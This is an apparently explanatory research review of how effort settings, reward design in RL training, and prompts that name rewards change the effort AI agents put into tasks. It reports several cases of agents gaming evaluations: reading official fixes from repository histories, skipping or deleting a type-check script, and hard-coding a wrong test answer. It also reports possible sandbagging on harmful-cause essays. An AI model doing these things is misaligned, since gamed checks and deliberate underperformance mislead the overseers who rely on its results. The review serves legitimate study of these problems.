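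Sun and colleagues tested eight models at several effort levels in 2026. To see how the setting affects cost when extra effort isn't needed, they looked at the tasks that a model solved at every level. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents that work through a command line, GPT-5.6 Sol cost 2.5 times as much at "xhigh", its second-highest named level, as at "low", and Claude Sonnet 5 cost three times as much. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents change the code of real software projects, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24, and it made about twice as many calls. The largest increase for any model was 42-fold.

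Models used more computation on these tasks at higher effort settings. Sun and colleagues compare effort to a fixed multiplier on computation, because a model at a high setting didn't return to the approach that had already worked with less computation at a low one. Their comparison leaves open how much a task's difficulty matters at any one setting. A hard task may still take ten times as many tokens as an easy one, with the setting multiplying both.

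Some of the extra work was checking. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest tested effort levels, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. Agents also used some of the extra work to look for the answer instead of working it out. The original SWE-Bench Pro left the official fixes in the projects' histories, and GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed the histories and restricted internet access, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77% to 59%.

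Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about the effort setting. They gave two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, six kinds of short reasoning problem, including sums and syllogisms, at three effort levels. On the sums, the models used nearly the same average number of reasoning tokens at low and high effort. On longer problems, the setting changed the number somewhat, but much less than the type of problem did.

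Both models used more tokens on problems that took people longer. Across the six kinds of problem, the correlation between token count and human time was about 0.89 at every effort level. Within arithmetic, the models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 cases, such as when a sum had three numbers instead of two. Hu and Wang infer that training fixes how much a model writes on each problem, and that the effort setting only imposes an upper limit.

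A limit would explain why the setting barely matters for a simple sum, which ends long before any limit applies. But the data would look the same if the setting had little effect for some other reason. The explanation also doesn't fit the newer models that Sun and colleagues tested. If the setting were only a limit, raising it should not increase token use on a task that the model had already finished well below the lower limit. The difference probably comes from both the models and the tasks, since an agent that can run more checks always has something else to use tokens on.

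*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) uses 151 results from seven benchmarks to assess whether the extra tokens are worthwhile. It compares neighbouring effort levels of the same model and scores each step up by dividing the change in accuracy, in percentage points, by the factor by which tokens increased. The approximate token increases below are calculated from those scores.

| Model and benchmark | Change of setting | Change in accuracy (points) | Tokens multiplied by about |
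|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, competition maths (AIME 2025) | medium to xhigh | +2.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.2, broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | medium to xhigh | +1.5 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.2, programming (LiveCodeBench) | medium to xhigh | −0.5 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5, science (GPQA Diamond) | high to xhigh | +0.3 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, science (GPQA Diamond) | high to max | −1.7 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, expert questions (HLE) | high to max | +2.4 | 1.6 |

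The setting raised token use in every case, but by very different factors, so "fixed multiplier" is only a rough description. The largest increases also weren't where extra tokens helped most. GPT-5.2 increased its tokens most on the knowledge test, where a model either remembers a fact or doesn't, and gained less there than in maths, where it added far fewer tokens. Wani and colleagues conclude that a task's structure predicts the benefit of reasoning better than its difficulty does. Tasks with steps that depend on one another benefit most.

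The drops in accuracy may be due to chance. The science test has 198 questions, so a 1.7-point drop is between three and four questions. Diminishing returns alone don't show that the effort was excessive, since that depends on how much the user cares about a right answer.

Sun and colleagues let models choose their own effort level after reading the task description, and the choices were no more consistently useful than random ones. A simple rule worked better, in which the model starts at the lowest level and tries again at the highest if its answer fails an outside check. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was 88.6% with this rule, compared with 83.0% when it always used the highest level, and the cost was 17% lower. Part of the improvement comes from having a second attempt. The rule also needs a reliable check, which isn't available for some tasks, such as summarizing twenty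 papers.

None of these three studies varied what a correct answer was worth, so they can't show whether agents use more time or tokens on tasks that are worth more. The closest evidence comes from *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which varied both the effort setting and the measure used to judge the agent's work. Two commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, built statistical models of how people played a word game. In each of the 140 valid runs, the researchers told the agent to do as well as possible on one measure and also recorded its score on a second.

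Between the lowest and highest effort settings, the typical number of new tokens rose from 29,400 to 91,600 for Claude Code and from 69,600 to 170,500 for Codex. Both agents also wrote longer programs. Results improved with effort on two of the four measures and stayed flat on the other two, and for Codex, token use was almost unrelated to quality. But on all four measures, agents did better when the measure was their stated target than when the researchers only recorded it. He and colleagues ran each combination only once, and the targets were instructions, not rewards. Still, the agents' work depended on what they expected someone to measure, even at the same effort setting.

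## How training updates raise or lower effort on weakly rewarded tasks

An agent can do careless work on a task even when careful work would earn more reward, because training may stop long before the agent reaches the best policy. Each update changes the policy only slightly. The size and direction of the change depend on how the training program turns rewards into advantages, and some common methods push the agent away from the policy that would earn the most reward.

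### Small rewards and small updates

The basic update from the opening section changes the policy in proportion to the advantage. If a developer cuts a task's reward to a tenth, every advantage on that task shrinks to a tenth, and so does the update.

Suppose an agent trains on an even mix of two equally difficult tasks, one paying 1 for success and the other 0.1. As in the earlier example without an effort cost, careful work succeeds 90% of the time and careless work 50%, so the agent should work carefully on both. To keep the example simple, let the policy have one adjustable number per task, which sets the probability p of careful work. If the task pays r, the average update to that number is proportional to

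$$0.4\,r\,p(1-p)$$

where 0.4 is the difference between the two success rates. Let the agent start out careful 10% of the time on each task. By the time it is careful 90% of the time on the task that pays 1, it is careful only about 13% of the time on the other, where it would need ten times as many updates to reach 90%. The average reward would give a developer little reason to continue, since fully careful work on the second task would raise it by less than 0.02.

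*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in a single agent that learned 57 Atari video games at once. The agent's average return (the total reward still to come) sometimes exceeded 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never exceeded 15 in Bowling. The size of an update depended on how large the rewards were, how often they came and how well the agent already played. As the agent improved at a high-scoring game, it earned more there and got even larger updates from it, which widened the gap between games.

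The usual remedy had been to clip every reward to a small fixed range. That changes the goal, since the agent then maximises how often it scores and not how much. PopArt instead keeps a running mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of the returns in each game i, and replaces the advantage with

$$\frac{G-\mu_i}{\sigma_i} - n_i(s)$$

where G is the return and nᵢ(s) is the network's prediction, on the same rescaled footing, of the return from situation s. Whenever μᵢ or σᵢ changes, the method adjusts the last layer of the network so that its predictions in ordinary game points stay the same.

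PopArt raised the median score of the agent trained on unclipped game scores from 0.3% to 107%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%. Without PopArt, this agent did little or no better than random play on at least half of the games. When rewards were clipped, PopArt raised the median from 60% to 111%.

An Atari agent that never learns a game fails because it is unable to play, not because it makes little effort. A language model, by contrast, can usually work carefully some of the time before reinforcement learning begins. Small updates or a penalty for departing from the original model would keep it close to its original behavior.

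### Scoring rollouts against their own group

A widely used method for comparing attempts at the same prompt is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the advantage of response i as

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

If four rollouts receive rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1. If the reward for success is only 0.1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, and the advantages are the same. Scaling all the rewards equally therefore doesn't change the advantages, so the agent in the example above would learn to be careful equally fast on both tasks.

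The same holds for the grader that gave a hasty summary 0.80 and a careful one 0.82, provided that it always gives those scores. Real graders are noisier. If scores also vary with a standard deviation of 0.05 for reasons unrelated to care, the average gap in advantage between careful and hasty summaries falls from 2 to about 0.4 in a large, evenly divided group. GRPO can therefore make up for a small difference in reward only if the grader's scores reflect that difference reliably.

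Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes a lot of weight. If one rollout in sixteen succeeds, its advantage is 3.9, whereas if eight succeed, each gets an advantage of 1. If persistence produced the rare success, this should help make persistence more common. Liu and colleagues regard the division as a bias because it gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the reward matters again.

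Another option is to divide by a standard deviation taken across the whole batch of prompts, which Liu and colleagues describe as the usual practice elsewhere in reinforcement learning. The table shows the advantage of the best rollout in each of three groups, assuming that those groups make up the batch and that the program subtracts each group's own mean.

| Rewards in the group | No division | Divided by the group's standard deviation | Divided by the batch's standard deviation |
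|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.72 |
| 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.17 |
| −0.01, −0.02, −0.03, −0.04 | 0.015 | 1.34 | 0.05 |

Only dividing by the group's own standard deviation puts the advantages for the first two tasks on the same scale. It also turns the trivial differences in the last row into the largest advantage in its column, which matters a great deal when an agent keeps failing.

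Without any division, the size of a task's updates depends on how much the rewards vary between attempts at the same prompt, as *GoLongRL* (2026) points out. A task can therefore pay well on average and still teach the agent slowly. (The paper's example is doubtful, though. It expects continuous scores to vary more than pass-or-fail ones, but among scores between 0 and 1 with a given average, pass-or-fail scores vary the most.)

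Tasks with equal advantages can also produce updates of different sizes, because the program multiplies each advantage by a gradient that depends on the text and the model. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO, drawing equally often from each task. In a mix of maths tasks, simple arithmetic produced squared gradients up to 33 times as large as the others did. This has roughly the effect of a learning rate 5.7 times higher, yet performance on arithmetic soon stopped improving. Rewards, advantages and text length did not explain the differences in gradient size between tasks. When Wu and colleagues gave more training to the tasks with larger gradients, average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons.

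### When every rollout fails

When all the rollouts in a group fail with the same reward, the agent learns nothing from them under GRPO, because each reward equals the group mean. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) gives an example with eight failed rollouts. In three, the agent ran code until it reached the eight-turn limit, and in four it used up its 8,192 tokens without running any code. All eight got an advantage of zero, so the update did not favor using the tools over ignoring them.

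This is common on hard tasks. If one rollout in fifty succeeds, 72% of groups of sixteen contain no success.

When every attempt in a group fails, a small length penalty makes the update favor shorter failures. Suppose four failures of increasing length score −0.01, −0.02, −0.03 and −0.04. The mean is −0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.0112, so the advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update reinforces the shortest failure more strongly than a correct answer in an evenly split group, where a correct answer gets an advantage of 1. Making the penalty a thousand times smaller would leave the advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor as the differences between scores.

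Training updates can change effort in the opposite direction from the one that maximises reward. Suppose that thorough attempts at a hard task succeed 5% of the time and incur a length penalty of 0.04, while quick attempts never succeed and incur a penalty of 0.01. If success gives a reward of 1, a thorough attempt averages 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01 and a quick one averages −0.01, so the agent would get more reward by being thorough.

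In a group of two thorough attempts and two quick ones, both thorough attempts fail about 90% of the time, and GRPO then gives them advantages of −1 and the quick ones +1. In most of the remaining cases, one thorough attempt succeeds and gets +1.73, while the other gets −0.62. Over all cases, the average advantage of a thorough attempt is about −0.85. Without the division by the standard deviation, it would be +0.01, which has the right sign. Larger groups reduce the problem only slowly, and with eight attempts of each kind the average is still about −0.6. GRPO therefore trains the agent to give up quickly, even though thorough attempts have the higher average reward.

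Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, found something similar in practice. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths problems for up to 1,200 steps, in groups of sixteen, and changed only the reward. The table gives accuracy and average response length on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
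| Correctness only | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Correctness minus a length penalty on every answer | 68.0% | 561 |
| Bonus for short correct answers, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Bonus for short correct answers, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| Adjustable bonus for short correct answers | 88.4% | 2,134 |

When the penalty applied to every answer, the model at first became more efficient, and after 400 steps it still scored 86.8% with 3,279 tokens. Then its answers became too short to solve many of the problems. On a much harder set of thirty competition problems, its accuracy fell from 30% to zero.

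All eight methods that attached a continuous length signal to wrong answers collapsed in this way, compared with one of the six others. A weight of 0.01 on wrong answers was enough to cause the collapse. However, the printed formula for that last series penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, the reverse of what Lee and colleagues' explanation assumes, so the run in the table is clearer evidence.

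In Lee and colleagues' explanation, the difference in correctness dominates in groups that contain both right and wrong answers, and the length penalty adds only a slight, steady push towards short answers. In groups with no right answer, the penalty alone determines the advantages, and the problem is that its push stays at full strength however small the difference in length becomes. The advantages in those groups are limited, although Lee and colleagues describe them as growing without limit when the lengths become nearly equal. A standardised score in a group of sixteen can't exceed about 3.9, and in their own two-answer example it is always 1.

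Penalising failures for their length doesn't always lead to collapse. *Learning to Route in Visual Space via Multi-Step Embedding Retrieval* (2026) trained a retrieval agent whose reward at first depended only on correct answers. The agent's rollouts grew longer, and more of them used up the budget. Subtracting 0.02 times each rollout's length from its reward, whether the answer was right or wrong, shortened the rollouts and kept test accuracy about the same. A weight of 0.05 lowered accuracy. The harm a penalty does probably depends on how often a group contains at least one success.

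### Charging only correct answers

One way to avoid rewarding quick failures is to give every wrong answer the same score. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, use the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} 1-\alpha\,\sigma(z) & \text{if correct} \\ 0 & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here z measures how long the answer is compared with other correct answers to the same problem, and σ maps z to a value between 0 and 1. Since α is less than 1, even the longest correct answer earns more than any wrong one. Like e1's cut-off, the penalty adjusts to the length of correct answers to each problem.

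After 100 training steps, a model with 7 billion parameters had cut its effort, measured in tokens, least on the hardest problems. It used about 50% fewer tokens on grade-school problems with similar accuracy, 30% fewer on harder problems with about 1% lower accuracy, and 16% fewer on a competition exam with slightly higher accuracy.

A correct answer can still get a negative advantage if its reward is below the group's mean. For example, if four answers get rewards of 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0, the mean is 0.625, so training makes the correct answer that scored 0.6 less likely. In an example in *DRPO* (2025), a length penalty moves the advantage of a correct answer from 1 to −0.17. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) notes that this may be unavoidable for correct answers of above-average length, because the advantages in a group must sum to zero. If such an answer was longer because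 the model checked its work, the update discourages checking.

When a bonus favors short correct answers and every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only because of length. GRPO scales up these differences, just as it does among failed answers. This creates pressure to write less on easy problems, and a habit of writing very little can spread to hard ones. That may be why one of Lee and colleagues' two runs with such a bonus collapsed.

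Lee and colleagues' adjustable version reduces the bonus when accuracy drops and measures length against the model's recent correct answers. It used 62% fewer tokens with almost no change in overall accuracy. Accuracy held steady or rose slightly on four of the five difficulty levels but fell from 78.4% to 74.6% on the hardest, a loss that an average over all the problems would mostly hide.

Restricting the bonus to correct answers also gives little protection if the model rarely gets anything right. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward of 5 for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning, and less for longer correct ones. The model learned to give an arbitrary number after almost no reasoning, and 1,270 of its 1,319 answers were wrong. Wrong answers earned no bonus, so the large bonus most likely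 reinforced a few short guesses that happened to be correct early in training.

Other designs relax the pressure where the agent struggles:

- *GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025) proposes dropping the length penalty on hard questions, or keeping only a standard penalty for overlong answers.
- The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one method that turns the penalty off when accuracy drops, and another that gives longer wrong answers a higher reward than shorter ones.
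- *Learning When to Stop* (2025) penalises only correct answers, so as not to discourage the model from trying harder on difficult inputs, and also centres the penalty on zero within each group. Even so, the model could still give up accuracy for shorter reasoning.

A fixed cut-off avoids the problem among failures because failures of every length score the same. *DLER* (2025) describes a simple truncation penalty that gives zero to any response over the limit. The cut-off used to train e1 has the same effect on failures.

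### Why wrong answers can grow longer

GRPO can also push in the opposite direction. Liu and colleagues point out that it divides each response's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in the response. With an advantage of −1, a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets −0.01 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens gets −0.001. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. The same division favours short answers among the correct ones.

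Liu and colleagues found this division by response length in all five open-source implementations of PPO they examined, although the published formula for PPO, an older and widely used training method, doesn't include it. Dr. GRPO removes the division. When the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, standard GRPO kept lengthening the model's responses even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. With Dr. GRPO, wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter.

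*RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives the same explanation and reports that a model trained on both its correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on the correct ones. The paper warns against reading the extra length as a sign that the model is learning to reason.

Without a length penalty, this bias occurs only when at least one attempt in the group succeeds, because otherwise all the advantages are zero. It therefore affects tasks that the agent sometimes gets right.

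When every rollout on a task fails and the developer penalises length, dividing each rollout's update by its length makes the model more likely to give up. The shortest failure has the largest positive advantage and the fewest tokens to spread it over, so each of its tokens gets a larger boost.

### Behaviour that the reward leaves out

A reward for correct answers does not directly depend on many kinds of effort, such as how often an agent searches or how soon it calls a tool, but training can still change them in either direction.

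Li and Shi (2026), in *Never Stop Thinking*, trained a voice agent that could act while the user was still talking. If someone began a long question with "the weather in Denver", the agent could look up the forecast before the question ended. Before the final stage of reinforcement learning, it used tools early on all such tasks. The first reward for that stage covered correctness, thoroughness and brevity but not timing, and early tool use fell to 21% of episodes. The agent answered just as accurately, but the user had to wait longer. When Li and Shi added a reward for acting early, the agent used tools early in 61% of episodes.

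An earlier stage of the same project affected thoroughness more directly. Li and Shi kept only rollouts that passed several checks, including limits on how much the agent said, and trained the model to imitate them. The agent then did worse on questions that required several tool calls in sequence. The developers had applied the same preference for brevity to every task, including those that needed more work. Later, rewarding thoroughness on those questions and brevity elsewhere recovered part of the loss. Li and Shi conclude that optimization sacrifices any quality the training signal leaves out to improve the ones it includes.

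An agent can also do more of something that its reward does not penalise. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a search agent with a reward based only on how well its answer matched the correct one. The agent made many needless searches, often with nearly identical queries, and its accuracy did not improve. Verma suggests that another search occasionally helps and rarely hurts, so the number of searches gradually rises unless something discourages it. It is unclear whether the missing penalty caused this behaviour, because the book gives no counts for it and the run that removed only the penalty on tool calls was paused after about 250 steps.

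Penalising searches regardless of the answer did not solve the problem. Verma also tried a reward that gave points for correctness and support from the retrieved text, and deducted them for tool calls, repeated queries and malformed commands. By step 1,000 the agent was making about one search per question and its training reward had risen to about 0.50, but its rate of exactly correct answers on separate test questions had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. The agent had found it easier to raise its reward through the other criteria than by answering correctly.

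Verma's remedy multiplies every reward term except correctness by a factor that is zero for a completely wrong answer and rises as the answer improves, so a failed rollout isn't penalized for searching a lot. As Verma acknowledges, this can't help on a task where the agent almost never earns any credit, because the factor stays near zero and the rollouts all score about the same.

### Matched tasks with different rewards

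No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a language model on tasks that differed only in reward size. Hessel and colleagues used games that differed in much more than their scores, and Wu and colleagues compared tasks without varying each task's reward. The claim that low reward in training leads to low effort therefore rests on calculation and related experiments.

A developer could test this directly by randomly dividing problems of equal difficulty into two sets, marking each set with a harmless label, and giving a reward of 1 for success on one set and 0.1 on the other. With no length penalty, a model trained with Dr. GRPO should learn the low-reward set more slowly, while a model trained with standard GRPO should learn both at the same rate.

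A length penalty would make reward size matter under standard GRPO too. Suppose a group contains two correct answers and two wrong ones, with one short and one long answer in each pair, and the penalty is 0.01 for a short answer and 0.04 for a long one. If the reward for success is 1, the short correct answer has an advantage of 1.03 and the long one 0.97. If the reward is 0.1, the advantages are 1.25 and 0.67. The gap grows from 0.06 to 0.57, so the pressure to shorten correct answers is almost ten times as strong on the task with the smaller reward.

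Running the experiment with and without the length penalty would help to show whether a difference in effort comes from slow learning or from an effort cost. Slow learning would be the likelier explanation if the difference appeared under Dr. GRPO without a penalty and shrank with further training. An effort cost would be likelier if the difference appeared under standard GRPO only when the developer penalised length.

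## Experiments that change the reward or outcome named in the task

Few people can retrain a model with different rewards, so researchers have run a simpler experiment than the matched-task design above. They keep the task fixed, add a sentence to the prompt saying what good work will earn, such as a $1,000 tip or a donation to charity, and check whether the work improves. This resembles the payoff test from the Parkinson's studies, except that the promised money is never paid.

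Naming a reward in a prompt changes only the model's input, whereas a reward that a grader gives during training changes the model's parameters. So if a model works harder after reading about a tip, it is responding to a cue in a way it must have learned earlier, from human writing or from reinforcement learning. The response could be a habit tied to certain words or a judgement about what a grader would accept.

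This limits what the experiments can show about weakly rewarded tasks. If a model skims papers because careful reading barely raised its score in training, it might keep skimming when a user offers money, because offers of money never went with higher scores. The e1 model wrote more when the prompt listed more points for a correct answer, but only after training in which more points meant a longer cut-off. An improvement is more informative than a null result, since it shows that the model can do better work than it usually does.

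### Tips and threats on hard questions

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, tested the popular belief that AI models do better when users tip or threaten them. According to Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, the prompts included tips of $1,000 and $1 trillion for a correct answer, and threats to punch the model or report it to HR. Neither tips nor threats had a meaningful effect on scores on challenging academic benchmarks. The prompt sometimes changed scores on individual questions a lot, but not predictably.

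The models may already have been doing as well as they could, in which case no offer would have helped. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an essay about a later project, describes how researchers checked for this. They wrote the strongest prompt they could think of, telling the model that it was competing for a prestigious award and should give its "absolute best effort". Scores did not improve on GPQA (science questions), AIME 2024 (competition maths) or LiveCodeBench (programming). If a direct demand for effort does not improve scores on a test, the fact that a tip does not improve them either is little evidence of how models respond to rewards. The researchers therefore looked for tasks on which the demand did help, and settled on writing tasks.

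### A writing contest with preferred prizes

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first measured each model's preferences by repeatedly asking it to choose between two outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or saving one cockroach. They then fitted a number, called a utility, to each outcome, so that a larger gap between two utilities meant a more predictable choice. The utilities correctly predicted about 94% of the choices set aside for checking. Models generally ranked more lives above fewer and people above animals. They also ranked people of some nationalities and religions above others, which their developers presumably didn't intend.

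Each model then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented the task as a contest and named something a sponsor would fund if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. A panel of three other models picked the better entry without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

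The panel found no winner in more than half of the 8,400 pairs. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the rest, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for these entries.

Zhou and Ackerman ran further contests with the same tasks and judges. The table gives the win rate of the entry listed first, again leaving out ties.

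| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 |
| Preferred outcome against care at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4 |
| Exhortation to try hard against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 |

In the exhortation test, both entries competed for the same prize, funding for care at a children's hospital, but one prompt ended with the instruction to "use the maximum care and effort available to you". This instruction reliably helped in 25 of the 28 combinations, and the three exceptions were all in translation. The models could therefore write better than they normally did, and the judges could detect the improvement.

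Some of that improvement may be due to length, since the judges tended to favour longer entries. Exhortation lengthened essays by an average of 17 words and failure reports by 66, while naming a preferred outcome lengthened essays by a third of a word. But the exhorted entries also used rarer words, and a separate model rated them higher on qualities such as depth of argument. In translation, where the original text restricts the length, exhorted entries still won 62% of the time.

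Several simple explanations for the null result fail. Weak preferences don't explain it, because the win rate should then have risen with the gap in utility, and it showed no reliable trend. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a contest with no prize. Entries for the preferred outcomes did no better than unexhorted entries for the hospital prize, which exhorted entries easily beat, so the models were not already doing their best. Zhou and Ackerman also tried turning on the models' reasoning for essays, and it made no difference.

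A reader of the essay objected that the models could probably tell the contest was fake. The reply was that the models' work did change when the same kind of prompt named a harmful cause, and that their written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. The second point is stronger. Developers train models to avoid subjects like bioweapons even in fiction and hypotheticals, so a model could react to a mention of them whether or not it believed the sponsor was real.

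The contest varied only the prize. The same judges compared the entries, and a better essay was just as likely to win with either prize. In training, better writing presumably raised a model's score by about the same amount whatever good cause the prompt mentioned, so a model that had learned to write for a grader had no reason to treat the prizes differently. The result is good evidence that these models don't write better for outcomes they say they prefer, but weak evidence about whether they learned to do less on weakly rewarded tasks.

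### Worse work for harmful causes

The harmful causes were ones that developers had probably trained models to oppose, such as research into bioweapons that target ethnic groups. Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals, then compared the remaining entries with entries for a contest that had no sponsor. Entries for a harmful cause won 40.5% of the time overall and 29.9% of the time among grant abstracts. Mentioning a sponsor doesn't explain this, because entries for preferred outcomes were about as good as entries written with no outcome named.

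Zhou and Ackerman say the result looks like sandbagging, but this has not yet been confirmed. Training a model to refuse harmful requests could also make it tend to write weaker text when it doesn't quite refuse.

The models thus did worse for causes they had reason to reject but no better for outcomes they liked. The same asymmetry may explain the one hint of an effect in the main contest, where the preferred side won 57.3% of the time in the 10% of pairs with the largest utility gaps. The essay attributes this to the models writing worse entries for policies they disliked. Their entries for policies they liked were no better than their entries for an unspecified prize.

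### Telling a model that effort is pointless

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) also found it easier to make work worse than to make it better. The researchers tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,305 small tasks, from explaining code to counting to a billion. They placed one of ten short passages, or nothing, before each task. Another model then scored each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities, including apparent effort.

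One passage told the model that the task was probably too difficult for it and that there was "no point in trying hard". Another presented the task as meaningless. Both reduced the effort score, overall performance and response length in every model.

When offered $1,000 for success, the models reported higher motivation, and when they could choose between two tasks, they more often picked the one that came with money. But their work improved only in some cases, and the effort score rose more than overall quality did. Threatening to take money away worked better than offering it in four of the five models, and it consistently made responses longer.

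Unlike the money, the discouraging passages and Zhou and Ackerman's exhortation mention effort directly. A model that has learned to follow instructions may treat "no point in trying hard" as permission, or even a request, to write less. It could therefore write less without estimating a reward and deciding that it is too small.

Nahum and colleagues go further and conclude that the models behave as if they have motivation. Models performed better on tasks for which they had reported more motivation, with an average correlation of 0.33. But the tasks differed, and a model might report low motivation for a task because it expects to do badly, as the essay on Zhou and Ackerman's work suggests. A model would do badly at counting to a billion, for example, however hard it tried. The added passages are better evidence because the task stays the same.

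### Credit for partial work

Telling a model how its work would count had a larger effect. In an August 2026 experiment, Qwen-3-Coder-30B, a coding model that doesn't write out reasoning, worked on a small Python package. It had to add a file, write a script that blocks any save while the code contains type errors (places where a program mixes up kinds of data, such as text and numbers), and save its changes. The prompt asked the model to fix any errors that came up. The experimenters had planted 10, 51 or 258 errors, and they ran each version 100 times with a limit of 100 steps per run.

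| Errors at the start | Quit without saving | Quit without repairing anything | Median steps before quitting | Saved by a workaround | Saved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1 | 56 | 25 | 15 |
| 51 | 64 | 50 | 20 | 33 | 0 |
| 258 | 76 | 71 | 17 | 22 | 0 |

The workarounds, which included skipping the check and deleting the script, did not become detectably more common as errors increased. With 100 runs per version, though, the experiment could have missed a change of less than about 19 percentage points. Quitting changed far more. Almost all the runs that quit had first attempted repairs when there were 10 errors, but almost none had when there were 258.

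This resembles the earlier calculation in which an agent that is penalized for each token should not start a task that is too hard. But the experiment doesn't show that Qwen weighed the work against anything. It ran the checker, saw the number of errors and stopped, without estimating how long the repairs would take. Each error needed about one changed line. The experimenters think Qwen was reacting by reflex to the large number of errors.

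They then kept the 258 errors and added a few sentences about grading. In one version, the model would get full credit for saving its changes with no errors left and nothing for partial repairs. In the other, its score would be the share of errors it fixed, even if it never saved. The experimenters scored the runs, but the model received no reward in either version.

Under partial credit, 41 runs in 100 began a repair that the type checker confirmed, compared with 1 in 100 under all-or-nothing grading and 2 in 100 when grading was not mentioned. The increase therefore came from the promise of partial credit, not from the mention of grading. No run finished the job, and 12 in 100 used a workaround under either rule. Another 18 of the partial-credit runs were still making repairs when they reached the step limit, so probably more than 41 started real work.

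One partial-credit run apparently reduced 258 errors to 1, but the remaining error was a broken line of code. A type checker usually stops at such a line and reports nothing else, so many of the original errors may still have been there. If the experimenters counted repairs by the drop in the error count, a few of the 41 may have the same problem. Even so, a gap between 41 and 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

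Under partial credit, each repair adds 1/258, or about 0.4%, of the full score. Under all-or-nothing grading, 200 repairs add nothing, and the experimenters say that 100 steps are not enough to fix all 258 errors. An agent that maximised the stated score would therefore repair errors only under partial credit, which is roughly what Qwen did.

But the new sentences also changed what the task appeared to be. In one all-or-nothing run, the model ended by saying that the existing errors were not part of the requirements. It is harder to read the task that way when the prompt defines the score as the share of errors fixed. Partial credit may therefore have worked because each repair earned credit, or because it made clear that the task was to make repairs. The model's output doesn't help distinguish these explanations, since it mentioned grading in only 7 runs under partial credit, compared with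 19 under the all-or-nothing rule.

A related test with DeepSeek v4 Pro varied how much credit a correct program would receive. The model had to write a function that recognises prime numbers and pass six tests, one of which wrongly treated 7 as not prime. It could get full marks only by writing the wrong answer into its program. A script that the model could read calculated the reward, either as 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, or as the share of tests passed. A correct program would score 0 under the first rule and 5/6 under the second.

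DeepSeek cheated more than ten times as often when the honest program earned nothing as when it earned partial credit. But reducing the amount of partial credit did not make the model cheat more, and if anything it cheated less. A reward-maximiser would have cheated more as the credit shrank. The test measures cheating, though, and a model that stops cheating isn't necessarily putting in more effort.

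Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, took fewer shortcuts when it was told that a grader would check more of its work. On a version of the type-error task, the experimenters told it that the grader would check only whether the files existed, or would also read the script, then the full set of changes, and finally the record of commands. Shortcuts became less frequent with each addition. For an agent that works for a score, a more thorough review has the same effect as a better grader in training, because bad work becomes less likely to pass.

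### Retrying a payment that always fails

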